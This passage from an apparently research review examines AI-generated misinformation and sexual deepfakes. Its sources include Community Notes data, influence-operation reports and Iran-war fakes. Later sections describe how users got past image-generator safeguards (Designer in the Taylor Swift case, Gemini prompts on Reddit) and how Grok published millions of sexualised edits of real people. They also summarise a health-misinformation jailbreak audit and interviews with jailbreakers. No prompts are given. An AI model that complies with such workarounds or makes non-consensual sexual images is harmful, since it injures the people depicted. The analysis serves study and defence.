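The number of AI-made images rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025. AI-made videos grew especially fast towards the end of the period, while edited media stayed fairly level. Several jumps followed the release of new tools, including free image generation in ChatGPT and the video generators Sora 2 from OpenAI and Veo 3.1 from Google. The tools plausibly caused the jumps, but a famous new tool also makes volunteers more suspicious, and the counts depend on how many volunteers are writing notes.

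The counts may also understate the growth. Chrysidis and colleagues tested whether six automated systems could tell AI-made images from real ones without the notes, and all six missed more of the newer fakes. Gemma 3 recognised 82% of the AI-made images from early 2023 but 62% of those from late 2025. If volunteers also find newer fakes harder to recognise, a growing share of them may be getting no note, or one that doesn't mention AI.

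The team measured popularity by adding up each post's likes, reposts and replies, and called the top 1% in each month viral. They then divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts, so a value of 1 means the category is as common among viral posts as among all posts. AI-made images averaged 1.56 and AI-made videos 1.25. The values were 1.02 for edited images and 1.13 for edited videos, and 0.91 for miscaptioned images and 0.97 for miscaptioned videos. If AI-made images were 16% of a month's images, a value of 1.56 would mean they made up about 25% of the viral images.

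Likes make up most of this total. The average post in Drolsbach and colleagues' data had about 10,000 likes and 1,400 reposts. Chrysidis and colleagues therefore also put likes, reposts and replies on a common scale to compare them. AI-made posts drew the most likes relative to reposts and replies, and miscaptioned posts drew the fewest, so people seem more inclined to argue about miscaptioned posts than AI-made ones.

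A repost shows a post to the sharer's own followers. A like may not show it to anyone directly, but platforms use likes to decide what appears in recommendation feeds. Many likes and comparatively few reposts therefore suggest that the fake posts spread more through feeds than from person to person. This is an inference, because the data do not record how each viewer came across a post.

### How quickly notes arrive

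AI-generated fakes take longer to receive their first note than miscaptioned or edited images and videos. The median time was 11.7 hours for AI-generated images, 9.4 for miscaptioned ones and 8.5 for edited ones. For videos, the medians were 11.3, 9.1 and 9.8 hours, respectively.

Among videos with notes, about 36% of the AI-made ones had a note on which raters reached a verdict, compared with 30% of the others. There was almost no gap for images, at 30.5% for AI-made, 30.4% for edited and 28.4% for miscaptioned ones. Most AI fakes with a note therefore never got a verdict. Chrysidis and colleagues write that AI content reaches consensus "more quickly", but they measured the number of notes it took (1.26 for AI-made videos and about 1.4 for the others), not the time.

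The researchers suggest that visible flaws and outside tools make it easier to settle whether something is an AI fake. About one in ten notes on AI-made media mentioned a particular AI system, sometimes by linking to an answer from Grok, the chatbot built into X. Such answers are weak evidence, because in the team's test a version of Grok classified 66% of images correctly and the best system reached 70%.

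The delay also complicates the finding that AI fakes are more viral. If notes slow sharing, a later note leaves more time for reposts. If AI fakes take longer to recognise, more people may have to see one before anybody writes a note, so the AI fakes in the record would be unusually popular. Either effect could account for part of the 16%.

### What noted posts leave out

A post enters these datasets only if somebody saw it, doubted it and wrote a note. The posts in the study by Drolsbach and colleagues averaged about two million views. A fake that reached 50 people has almost no chance of appearing there, so the data can't show how many AI fakes fail to spread. The 7.33% figure is the AI share of posts with a displayed correction, not of all false posts on X, and it doesn't measure how often AI images mislead people.

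Many posts also drop out after someone has written a note. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* reports that volunteers wrote notes on about 1.02 million posts over four years, but many of these notes were never shown to the public. Chrysidis and colleagues also lost all posts that users had deleted or that came from accounts X had suspended, and these may include some of the worst fakes.

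The record also depends on which posts volunteers choose to note. X lets ordinary users request a note, and *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) found that posts with requests averaged 5,284 reposts, twice as many as posts with notes (2,646). So volunteers miss some of the very popular posts that users most want checked. *Request a Note* (2025) found that requested posts were more likely to get a note if they were about entertainment or finance. This could raise the share of AI fakes in the record, because AI fakes are more often about entertainment. It probably doesn't explain why AI fakes in the record are more entertaining than the other fakes there, since the same preference applies to both groups. In general, comparisons between noted posts are more reliable than totals based on them.

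### Image reposts on Reddit

On Reddit, researchers don't need to rely on notes, because they can collect posts whether or not anyone has corrected them. In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) collected 5,660 posts from five forums, on politics, conservatism, conspiracy theories, propaganda posters and deepfakes. They grouped posts that shared an image address or a repost link, and similar posts by the same author, into 1,804 cascades. They report predicting which cascades would be viral with an AUC of 0.998. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen viral cascade above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

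The score is so high because the predictors already reflect cascade size, which is the outcome. The strongest predictors were counts of the posts in each cascade that software had flagged as AI-generated or as misinformation. A cascade with 20 flagged posts must have at least 20 posts. Even if the software flagged 30% of posts at random, a cascade of 40 posts would have about 12 flags, while a cascade of two would usually have one or none. A model could then identify the large cascades by their flag counts, without learning anything about AI or falsehood.

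The outcome, cascade-level virality, is also close to a measure of cascade size. Chauhan and colleagues defined it as the average number of steps between two posts in a cascade. When a post had no link to an earlier one, they attached it to the post that came just before it. This turns most cascades into chains regardless of who copied whom, and the average distance in a chain of n posts is (n + 1)/3. In all four groups the paper compares, the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, as in a pure chain.

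Their comparison of cascade sizes has the same weakness. Cascades flagged as both AI-generated and misinformation averaged 27 posts, while those with neither flag averaged about 2. If a few mistaken flags were enough to put a cascade in the first group, large cascades would end up there more often because they have more posts to mislabel. The cascades with both flags also reached an average of only 1.1 forums and took an average of 58 days to get their first repost. That looks more like people uploading an old picture again than a fake spreading quickly through a network.

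The flags are doubtful. The misinformation classifier agreed with human reviewers on 79.5% of 100 post titles, and the AI classifier was right about 91% of 109 test images. But posts with the AI flag were on average 1,313 days old, almost the same as posts with neither flag (1,326 days). The popular image generators opened to the public only in 2022, so AI images should be much newer, and many of the flagged images were probably not AI-made.

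A separate model predicted the popularity of single posts, where counting flags can't help. It had an AUC of 0.83 and was right 87% of the time. Only the top fifth of posts counted as viral, so a model that called every post unpopular would have been right about 80% of the time. Posts with only the AI flag received the least engagement of any group, with an average score of 1,809, compared with 6,321 for posts with neither flag. This is the reverse of the pattern on X, but the labels are too unreliable for a meaningful comparison.

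### The reach of organised operations

Developers can see some of the failures that notes miss, because they know which users generated the content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes several covert influence operations, which are campaigns that hide who is behind them. All used AI-generated content, but they reached very different numbers of people.

In an operation linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, one user generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more to the number of views than the use of AI did.

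This is almost a natural experiment, since the same tool produced all six texts at the same time, but it is very small and the tweets were not identical. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its product isn't what makes propaganda succeed. Still, the gap is so large that small differences in wording are unlikely to explain it. Follower counts don't fully explain it either, since the larger account got about one view for every four followers and the smaller one about one for every 15.

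Other operations did badly on social media but got articles published by news outlets. One generated comments and articles supporting a Russian man arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles. Another, probably run from Russia, placed articles in African news outlets under the name of an academic who doesn't appear to exist. OpenAI found 53 articles online under that name.

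OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far they spread beyond their original audience. It put both of these operations at the low end of level 4 because news media had carried their material. It rated Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, at the top of level 3. So a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience.

The least successful campaign targeted Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan it, and the model refused. The campaign apparently went ahead with other tools, but it would not show up in a study of noted posts. OpenAI found related videos on YouTube with no more than four views each, and the most popular picture it found on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108 views. According to the user's own status report, platforms removed almost 200 of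 the campaign's accounts within days.

### Footage of the Iran war

The New York Times (2026), in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, counted more than 110 distinct AI-made images and videos from the first two weeks of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. This is a minimum, since it includes only the fakes that the reporters found. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, estimated that AI-generated footage and fake satellite pictures of the war had attracted hundreds of millions of views, according to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*.

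The most detailed count comes from *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. The institute's analysts identified two coordinated networks on X from their reposting patterns, frequent name changes and account details. In the war's first month, 23 accounts in one network drew 772 million views, and 18 accounts in the other drew 370 million.

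That total covers everything the accounts posted, and much of it was not AI-made. One of the most popular posts listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. *Iran war highlights dangers of AI-generated media* (2026), ISD's summary of an Associated Press story, attributes the billion views to posts from accounts that were circulating AI-generated content. Readers could easily take this to mean that AI fakes received a billion views. The study's best figure for a single AI fake is more than 11 million views, for a video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv that was labeled as AI-generated. ISD also thinks the networks may have inflated their popularity.

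The ISD study complicates OpenAI's conclusion about followers. The accounts in the larger network had slightly under a million followers combined, yet they drew hundreds of millions of views. ISD attributes this reach to X's "For You" feed, where its analysts kept seeing the posts, and to large accounts that reposted or replied to them. Accounts with more than 500,000 followers did so about 100 times. An account can evidently reach a huge audience without many followers if a feed or a larger account spreads its posts.

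### Whether easier production matters

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They reason that extra supply increases consumption only if false content is scarce or people want more of it than they can find, and they think neither is the case. Falsehoods were already easy to make before generative AI, and a huge number went unnoticed. Most false content is consumed by a small group of strongly partisan or distrustful people, who easily find it. Attention is also limited, so new fakes mostly compete for the same views.

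They respond similarly to the worry about better fakes. People could already make convincing pictures with Photoshop, and often didn't bother. Most people see little misinformation, so they would rarely notice an improvement in its quality. The expensive part of targeting people with tailored fakes is reaching them, and generative AI doesn't make that cheaper. They concede that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that the 2024 elections confirmed this view, since the predicted flood of AI fakes made little difference.

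The OpenAI cases fit this argument. The campaign against Takaichi had plenty of content but almost no audience, and one prompt produced both popular and unpopular content. AI video is also plentiful. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that the main AI video services produce at least 6.2 billion videos a year, while Chrysidis and colleagues found only about 11,000 notes on AI-made videos across five years. Most generated videos are presumably harmless or never posted, and most of the misleading ones probably go unseen.

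Fact-checkers' records show a similar pattern. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that includes fact-checking organisations, tracks the share of its members' articles that deal with AI-generated or AI-altered content. The share was 16% in December 2025, a record at the time, according to EDMO (2026). It was 17% in February 2026, and EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) gives 15% for the latest month. The share rose and fell in between, without a steady climb. However, fact-checkers can only write so many articles, so a stable share could hide a growing number of fakes.

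The virality results imply only a small increase in total reposts. If 7.33% of noted posts are AI-made and each gets 16% more reposts than it otherwise would, total reposts of noted posts rise by about 1%, even if the extra reposts don't replace any others. But this assumes that the same people would have posted something equally misleading without AI. The calculation leaves out fakes that would not exist without AI, and their number can't be determined from noted posts.

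If demand for misinformation is fixed, AI fakes should replace older kinds rather than add to them, but the data are slightly against this. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-made media rose while edited media stayed level and miscaptioned media remained the largest group, with no sign that AI fakes were crowding out the rest. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* weights posts by how many people saw them, which comes closer to measuring consumption. Between its two measurements, the share of misinformation in its samples rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, whereas fixed demand should have kept these figures roughly level. However, two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and the published headline figures do not establish that AI caused the rise.

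The limit that Simon, Altay and Mercier describe may also be higher than they assumed, because they treat the demand as a demand for misinformation, and far more people want to be amused than misled. Much of what Drolsbach and colleagues found was entertaining and hard to believe, and people liked it anyway. ISD thinks the two pro-Iran networks aimed to amuse their audience more than to deceive it.

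Wars come closest to justifying worry about AI-generated misinformation, because many people want footage in the first hours after an attack and little of it exists. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* describes this gap in the Iran conflict. AI can fill it almost immediately, and X pays some users based on how many views they get. But much of the false footage of the Iran war was old video with a new caption, Jewish News reported, and people could post that long before image generators existed.

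## Incidents in which workarounds and fake images spread together

Community Notes data rarely show how people made the fakes they posted, and collections of jailbreak prompts don't show what people did with the prompts. Both are visible in a few incidents where the same people exchanged ways around an image generator's rules and posted the resulting pictures. Journalists and research groups have reconstructed three of these incidents from posts, dates and company statements. This evidence can establish the order of events and the route an item took, but not how typical an incident was, because few people investigate one until it becomes notorious or a reporter comes across it.

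In all three incidents, people made sexual images of others without their consent. Probably few viewers mistook the images for photographs, so they are misinformation only in the broad sense that they show a real person in a scene that never happened. The images harm that person whether or not anyone believes they are real.

### The Taylor Swift images, January 2024

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, concluded that they probably came from a 4chan community whose members made such images as a kind of game. According to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024), one thread included a challenge to get past the safeguards of image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E and Microsoft's Designer. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes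 Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) describes daily competitions that had gone on for weeks.

Members of the thread praised pictures they liked and asked for the prompts behind them. Within the group, pictures therefore drew interest to the workarounds that had produced them. A collection of prompt texts alone would not show this. Cristina López G., an analyst at Graphika, said the members saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". According to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*, she also said that Swift wasn't the public figure they targeted most often.

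The first explicit AI image of Swift appeared in the 4chan thread on 6 January. The New York Times' account places such images on a website for sexualised pictures of celebrities on 15 January, on Telegram on 17 January and on X on 18 January. They reached a mass audience on X only on 24 January. According to Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, reporters at the technology site 404 Media found that the same images had been posted in a Telegram group a day before they flooded X.

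These dates are consistent with the images spreading from 4chan to Telegram to X, but they don't prove it. People in the Telegram group were using Designer too, so they could have made some of the images themselves. The dates may also refer to different images, since an early image of Swift on 4chan may not be one of those that later went viral.

The reach figures also differ. Platformer quotes The Verge's report that one post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in about 17 hours, before X suspended the account. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* gives 27 million views and 260,000 likes in 19 hours. View counts only go up, so The Verge and NBC New York either looked at different posts or checked the count at different times.

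The post had 45 million views and 24,000 reposts, or about 1,900 views per repost. The average AI fake in the data of Drolsbach and colleagues had about 1,700, so the post's ratio was ordinary, though it had far more views and reposts than usual. Some of those views came through X's own ranking. In some regions a phrase about the images became a trending topic, which showed them to people who followed none of the accounts involved. This kind of spread is broadcast, whereas the earlier spread between small groups with overlapping interests looks more like contact.

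Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story gaining attention, according to Platformer. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* describes how the company added further protections to Designer after reporters linked the tool to the images. OpenAI denied that anyone had made the images with ChatGPT or with its service for software developers. This is consistent with the link to Designer because Designer is Microsoft's product, although VentureBeat notes that it runs on OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

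X took longer. After it suspended the account, other users kept reposting the pictures, and fans organised to report them in bulk. X then blocked searches for Swift's name over the weekend and restored them on the evening of Monday 29 January, according to Entertainment Tonight's *Taylor Swift Searches Restored on X After AI-Generated Explicit Images Scandal*. During the block, a slightly different form of the search still returned posts about her, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. The block came about three days after the peak and could only stop people who were looking for the images, not those who saw them in a feed.

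Publicity led Microsoft to close a workaround that had circulated for weeks in small groups with little notice, but the publicity also brought the pictures to more people.

### The Reddit thread about Gemini and ChatGPT, December 2025

The second incident was much smaller. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises an investigation by the technology magazine WIRED, which found a Reddit thread where users exchanged prompts and techniques for making Google's Gemini alter the clothing of women in photographs. One user posted a photo of a fully clothed woman and asked others to change it, and another replied with an AI-generated fake. After WIRED alerted Reddit, the platform's safety team removed the request and the fake. Reddit also banned the forum that hosted the thread.

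Mwende gives no figures for how many people read the thread or saw the image, and nothing in her account suggests that either reached a mass audience. Far more people probably learned from WIRED's article than from the thread that such edits were possible. Mwende also does not date the thread in her summary, which appeared on 24 December, after Reddit had removed the material.

The person asking in the thread needed no technique, because someone else supplied the finished picture. It is also unclear how much technique anyone needed. In WIRED's limited tests, simple requests in plain English could still turn photos of clothed women into fakes in bikinis. If that was generally true, the thread's main effect was to let people know that the chatbots would do this and give them an approving audience.

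OpenAI told WIRED that it had loosened some restrictions earlier in 2025 on adult bodies in nonsexual situations, but that it still forbids users to alter someone's likeness without consent and may ban accounts for it. Google said that its policies prohibit using its tools for sexually explicit content and that it keeps updating those tools. In Mwende's account, neither company mentioned a specific fix. When a company's terms of use forbid something its model still allows, users can break the rules without needing much of a jailbreak.

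### Requests to Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026

The gap in Grok was publicly visible on X, where Grok has an account. When a user tags it under a post and asks for a change to the picture, it publishes the altered picture as a reply. Anyone reading the thread could see that the request had worked and reuse it, without having to find a forum or ask for a prompt.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found that 95.3% of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January were replies to other posts. In 97.5% of cases, the person replying was not the author of the original post. These figures cover every kind of mention, of which at least a quarter were requests for images, but they still show that people mostly used Grok on other people's posts.

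*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a 404 Media report from May 2025 that Grok would already undress women in public on X. The scale increased at the end of the year. X launched a new image-editing feature on 29 December, according to Holyrood, and on 31 December Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counts 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a 14-fold rise.

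Musk's post and the new feature came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, put the total from 29 December to 8 January at 4.6 million. If the two totals are comparable, Grok published roughly 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December, or 100,000 a day. That is well above the average of 35,000 a day for the nine-day period that includes those two days, but far below the 490,000 a day that followed. The totals are rounded, so this is only a rough sign that the launch started the rise and that Musk's post, or the imitation that followed it, accounted for most of it.

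Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. They counted different things:

| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in underwear or swimwear | 65%, or 3 million of 4.6 million |
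| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53%, with no estimate of the total |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and a second to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Chance would change the result from a random sample that large by less than one percentage point, so the gap between 41% and 65% comes almost entirely from what each group counted and how strictly its software classified images. The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

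None of the three measured consent, so their totals include images made by people who asked Grok to alter pictures of themselves, as Musk's post might have encouraged them to do. Other researchers' figures vary much more. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot. The detection company Copyleaks found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, an estimate it called conservative, according to Indicator. The total from Conger and colleagues works out at about 140 a minute over nine days. Copyleaks counted only images in the stream it was watching, so its figure is best read as a minimum.

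These image counts don't show how many people saw the images. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote on 6 January that a four-day period had brought the highest engagement in X's history, but he didn't mention the images, and other events could have contributed.

By 3 January, a post from Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards", according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, though a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its developer knew or intended. On 8 January, or 9 January in some accounts, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. This cut the number of images sharply, but paying users could still have Grok undress people in images, as Futurism noted. On 14 January, two weeks after the surge began, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing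 clothing, for any user. By then, governments in several countries had started investigations.

Conger and colleagues reported that by 22 January, Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still producing images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 images of children that CCDH had identified were still on X on 15 January.

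Most of the requests on X were too plain to count as jailbreaks, and people traded workarounds for Grok elsewhere. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* also cites a January 2026 404 Media article about a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly jailbroke Grok. So the most skilled users were in a semi-private channel, while most of the images came from people who had seen someone else's request succeed.

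### How much false content needs a jailbreak

Of the three incidents, only the Swift images clearly depended on getting past a working safeguard. The safeguard in the Reddit thread was weak, and X had hardly any safeguards until January. Patching jailbreaks can reduce false content only where people needed a jailbreak to make it.

Many fakes break no rule when someone makes them. A generator that refuses sexual images of real people may still produce an image of a burning building, which becomes misinformation when someone posts it with the name of a city and a date. The developer can't easily forbid such an image, because it could also illustrate a novel. Rules on images of politicians vary, and some generators enforce few. Bouchaud found that 6% of the Grok images depicted public figures, about a third of them political, with no apparent barrier to their use in propaganda.

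Users of open-weight models need no workaround, because they can run the model without its filters or retrain it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that groups devoted to non-consensual images formed within months of the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Their members shared modified versions of the model and ways around its safety measures.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence on which tools people use. It covers 41 days of posts, from 27 January to 8 March 2026, on a 4chan board where users request and exchange sexual fakes. The researchers identified 24,105 such images and videos and used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each one. One family of open models accounted for 42.4% of the fully generated images, and a single open model accounted for 66.5% of the videos. They saw only a few cases of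 people jailbreaking general-purpose services.

The detector's classifications are uncertain, and the researchers left out partly altered photographs because the detector often classified these as real. Some of the images it attributed to other models could have come from commercial services. Even so, people on a board where many were making forbidden pictures rarely mentioned jailbreaks, which is hard to explain if jailbreaks were the main method.

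The same study suggests that the famous incidents are unusual. About 56% of the fakes on the board depicted people who weren't celebrities. The software used to identify celebrities was right on 88 of 100 test images, so that share alone doesn't settle which group was larger, but about 75% of the 16,876 requests on the board were also for pictures of people who weren't celebrities. Those images seldom left the thread where they first appeared, whereas fakes of one celebrity turned up in 38 threads. Incidents that reach the news therefore overrepresent famous people and images that spread widely. Someone whose classmate requested a fake of her, and who may never find out, is a more typical target on this board than Taylor Swift.

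People on such forums often share tools. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. On 4chan they found 156 add-on files that adapt an image model to a particular person, aimed at 141 female celebrities. On Reddit they found links to 54 commercial apps for undressing people in photos. In 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making images, they found a link to members who taught others by answering questions and following up when something went wrong. This teaching is closer to person-to-person contact than anything in the Grok episode, and it doesn't stop when a developer patches a chatbot.

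Safeguards on popular services still matter. The 4chan board produced about 590 fakes a day. On the lowest of the three estimates, Grok's account published about 200,000 sexualised images a day, more than 300 times as many. The board is one forum among many, but the comparison shows how many images people can produce when a large platform includes an easy tool with weak limits. Skilled users on the board could do as much harm to any one person, but Grok let people with no skill do it immediately and in front of an audience.

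Text may work differently, since a person can write a false claim without a model. Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025), in *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, tested how easily jailbroken models produce medical falsehoods and whether the results resemble what people post. They used three false claims: that COVID-19 vaccines cause mpox, that colloidal silver is a safe treatment, and that the pandemic was a hoax. They had GPT-3.5 write the prompts and kept revising until 109 jailbreaks worked on GPT-3.5 itself. They ran each one three times on GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, which gave 981 answers.

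The attack success rate was 89% for Llama, 86% for GPT-3.5 and 81% for Gemini. The rate for GPT-3.5 is bound to be high, since the researchers had kept only prompts that worked on it. The other two rates are more informative because they show that most of the prompts also worked on models they weren't written for. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the models people use now. In the main experiment, the researchers also didn't test the same requests without a jailbreak. The models may have produced some of these falsehoods anyway, since the early GPT-3.5 that Shen and colleagues tested often answered forbidden questions without a jailbreak.

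Hussain and colleagues then compared the jailbroken answers with 791 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Both relied on fake sources and claims to authority, but the models wrote structured arguments while Reddit users used more personal anecdotes. Simple classifiers based on words and short phrases distinguished the two 99.0% of the time, but told true health posts on Reddit from false ones only 86.5% of the time.

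The 99% score can't prove that jailbroken models produce almost none of the health misinformation on Reddit, because all the jailbroken answers were about three claims, while the Reddit posts covered health in general. Of the 791 posts, 631 came from an older collection that the researchers had filtered with broad words such as "medicine", and only 72 came from their own search for posts on vaccines, COVID-19, mpox and related subjects. A classifier could do very well by learning to label any text that mentions "colloidal silver" as a jailbroken answer. The jailbroken answers were also unedited, and anyone who wanted to fool a forum could ask for an anecdote or rewrite the text before posting it.

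The Reddit posts show that people posted plenty of health misinformation without jailbreaks. One of the three collections, which supplied 88 of the false posts, dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The mistakes in it were often of a kind that no safety rule could catch, such as a patient who had done well on a drug recommending it to everyone else.

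## Interviews, surveys and experiments on why people share

Records of posts seldom show why people posted them. Researchers have learned about the motives of people who share jailbreaks mostly from interviews and from reading what these people write to one another. For false content, researchers rely more on experiments, in which people look at headlines or videos and say whether they would share them. Experiments are better at separating causes, but they usually measure what people say they would do, and most use ordinary false headlines rather than AI-made fakes.

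### Hobbyists who break chatbots

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who deliberately tried to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The researchers began with the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each one to suggest others. The 28 included software engineers, academics, students, an artist, a professional security tester and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. At least half had postgraduate degrees, and 24 were men. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't men, and only four agreed.

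Inie and her colleagues used grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis. They attached short labels, such as curiosity, popularity or limit-testing, to more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts. They sorted the resulting 265 labels into 16 categories, then linked the categories into an account of what people did and why. Two researchers labelled the first three interviews together. One of those three interviewees then joined the team, and the first author labelled 13 of the interviews alone, so the account partly reflects an insider's views and one reader's judgement.

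Most of the interviewees did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Another described spending an hour or two on a question he hadn't meant to pursue. Many also worried about what the technology might do, including a man who wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't have his models under control. Some did this work for a living, and one hoped to be hired to do it. Many mentioned getting credit on social media. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a pop song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result.

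Inie and colleagues use "most" for more than 14 of their 28 participants, "many" for 7 to 13, and "some" for 4 to 6. They otherwise avoid counting because they wanted to find the range of motives, not how common each one is. The study therefore doesn't show whether status matters more than curiosity, even within this group.

The researchers did not identify protest against restrictions as a motive. The subject evidently came up, since "censorship" and "unwanted safety" are among the 265 labels, but the researchers left both in an uncategorised group. Perhaps few interviewees felt strongly about it. Or people who resent the rules may describe breaking them as a game, or gather in places where the researchers did not recruit.

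People can jailbreak a chatbot for fun without telling anyone, so their motives for sharing are a separate matter, which the interviewees' descriptions of their social life help explain. One said that the whole scene was perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who built on each other's ideas in group chats much as actors do in improvised comedy. They were careful to give credit. A blogger who had compiled other people's jailbreaks insisted that he hadn't invented them, though a collection of posts would make him look like a prolific source. Publishing jailbreaks earned people in this group thanks and attention, and almost never criticism. The blogger was the only interviewee who reported a complaint about it, and he had received just one.

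People who agree to an interview about jailbreaking probably have little to hide. Inie and colleagues define the activity they studied as non-malicious and concede that interviewees would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They also started with the most active posters, which excludes most of the people who share. In the 2023 prompt collection, 79% of accounts posted a jailbreak only once, and people who copy a prompt but never post are even harder to find. The interviews took place before large prompt-sharing sites became the main source of new jailbreaks in that collection, so they describe a small, sociable group from the earliest days of jailbreaking.

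### Workarounds for a political cause

In *Say it's only fictional*, a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, Molas and Lopes (2024) studied people who would be much less likely to volunteer for a study. They searched discussions in far-right groups on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit for posts that mentioned AI, and found more than 100 from late 2023 to the summer of 2024, with 7,082 replies and thousands of pictures and videos. They then selected 337 relevant messages, comments and images by hand.

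Users in these groups asked which tools to use, tested tools for one another, and commented or voted on the results. Some of this resembles the cooperation among Inie's hobbyists. One man who had dubbed a Nazi meeting into English planned to share his technique once he had perfected it, because it would help others. A hobbyist succeeds by getting a forbidden answer and can then discard it, but the far-right users wanted songs, jokes and pictures that would make their ideas seem normal to a wider public. They sometimes made something with a less restrictive tool and then returned to a popular platform to spread it.

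That difference affected what they shared in public. Members warned each other not to post prompts, or asked for them by private message, because they feared losing their accounts. Some worried that Microsoft could trace pictures back to its image generator. So members shared the pictures openly but often kept the prompts private, much like the secretive Discord group in the 2023 collection.

Some users also offered money. Molas and Lopes found prices from $2 for a post to $25 for five minutes' work. They calculate that a person could earn up to $2,400 a day, but this assumes eight hours of uninterrupted work at the highest price, and they don't report anyone earning it. The buyers were paying for finished content, which they could use without the jailbreak behind it, so this trade could spread fakes without spreading jailbreaks. Security companies have also seen jailbreaks themselves advertised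 on Telegram.

Molas and Lopes found political motives partly because they studied far-right groups, so their 337 items can't show what share of all jailbreak users have such motives. They also had to infer intentions from posts full of jokes and coded language. Even so, their report describes a kind of sharer whom the interviews missed, one with good reason to keep a working prompt hidden.

### Inattention to accuracy

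The best-known explanation for why people share false content is inattention. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people often share false news because they aren't thinking about whether it is true. When asked directly, people can tell true headlines from false ones fairly well, and most say accuracy matters to them, yet this has surprisingly little effect on what they say they would share.

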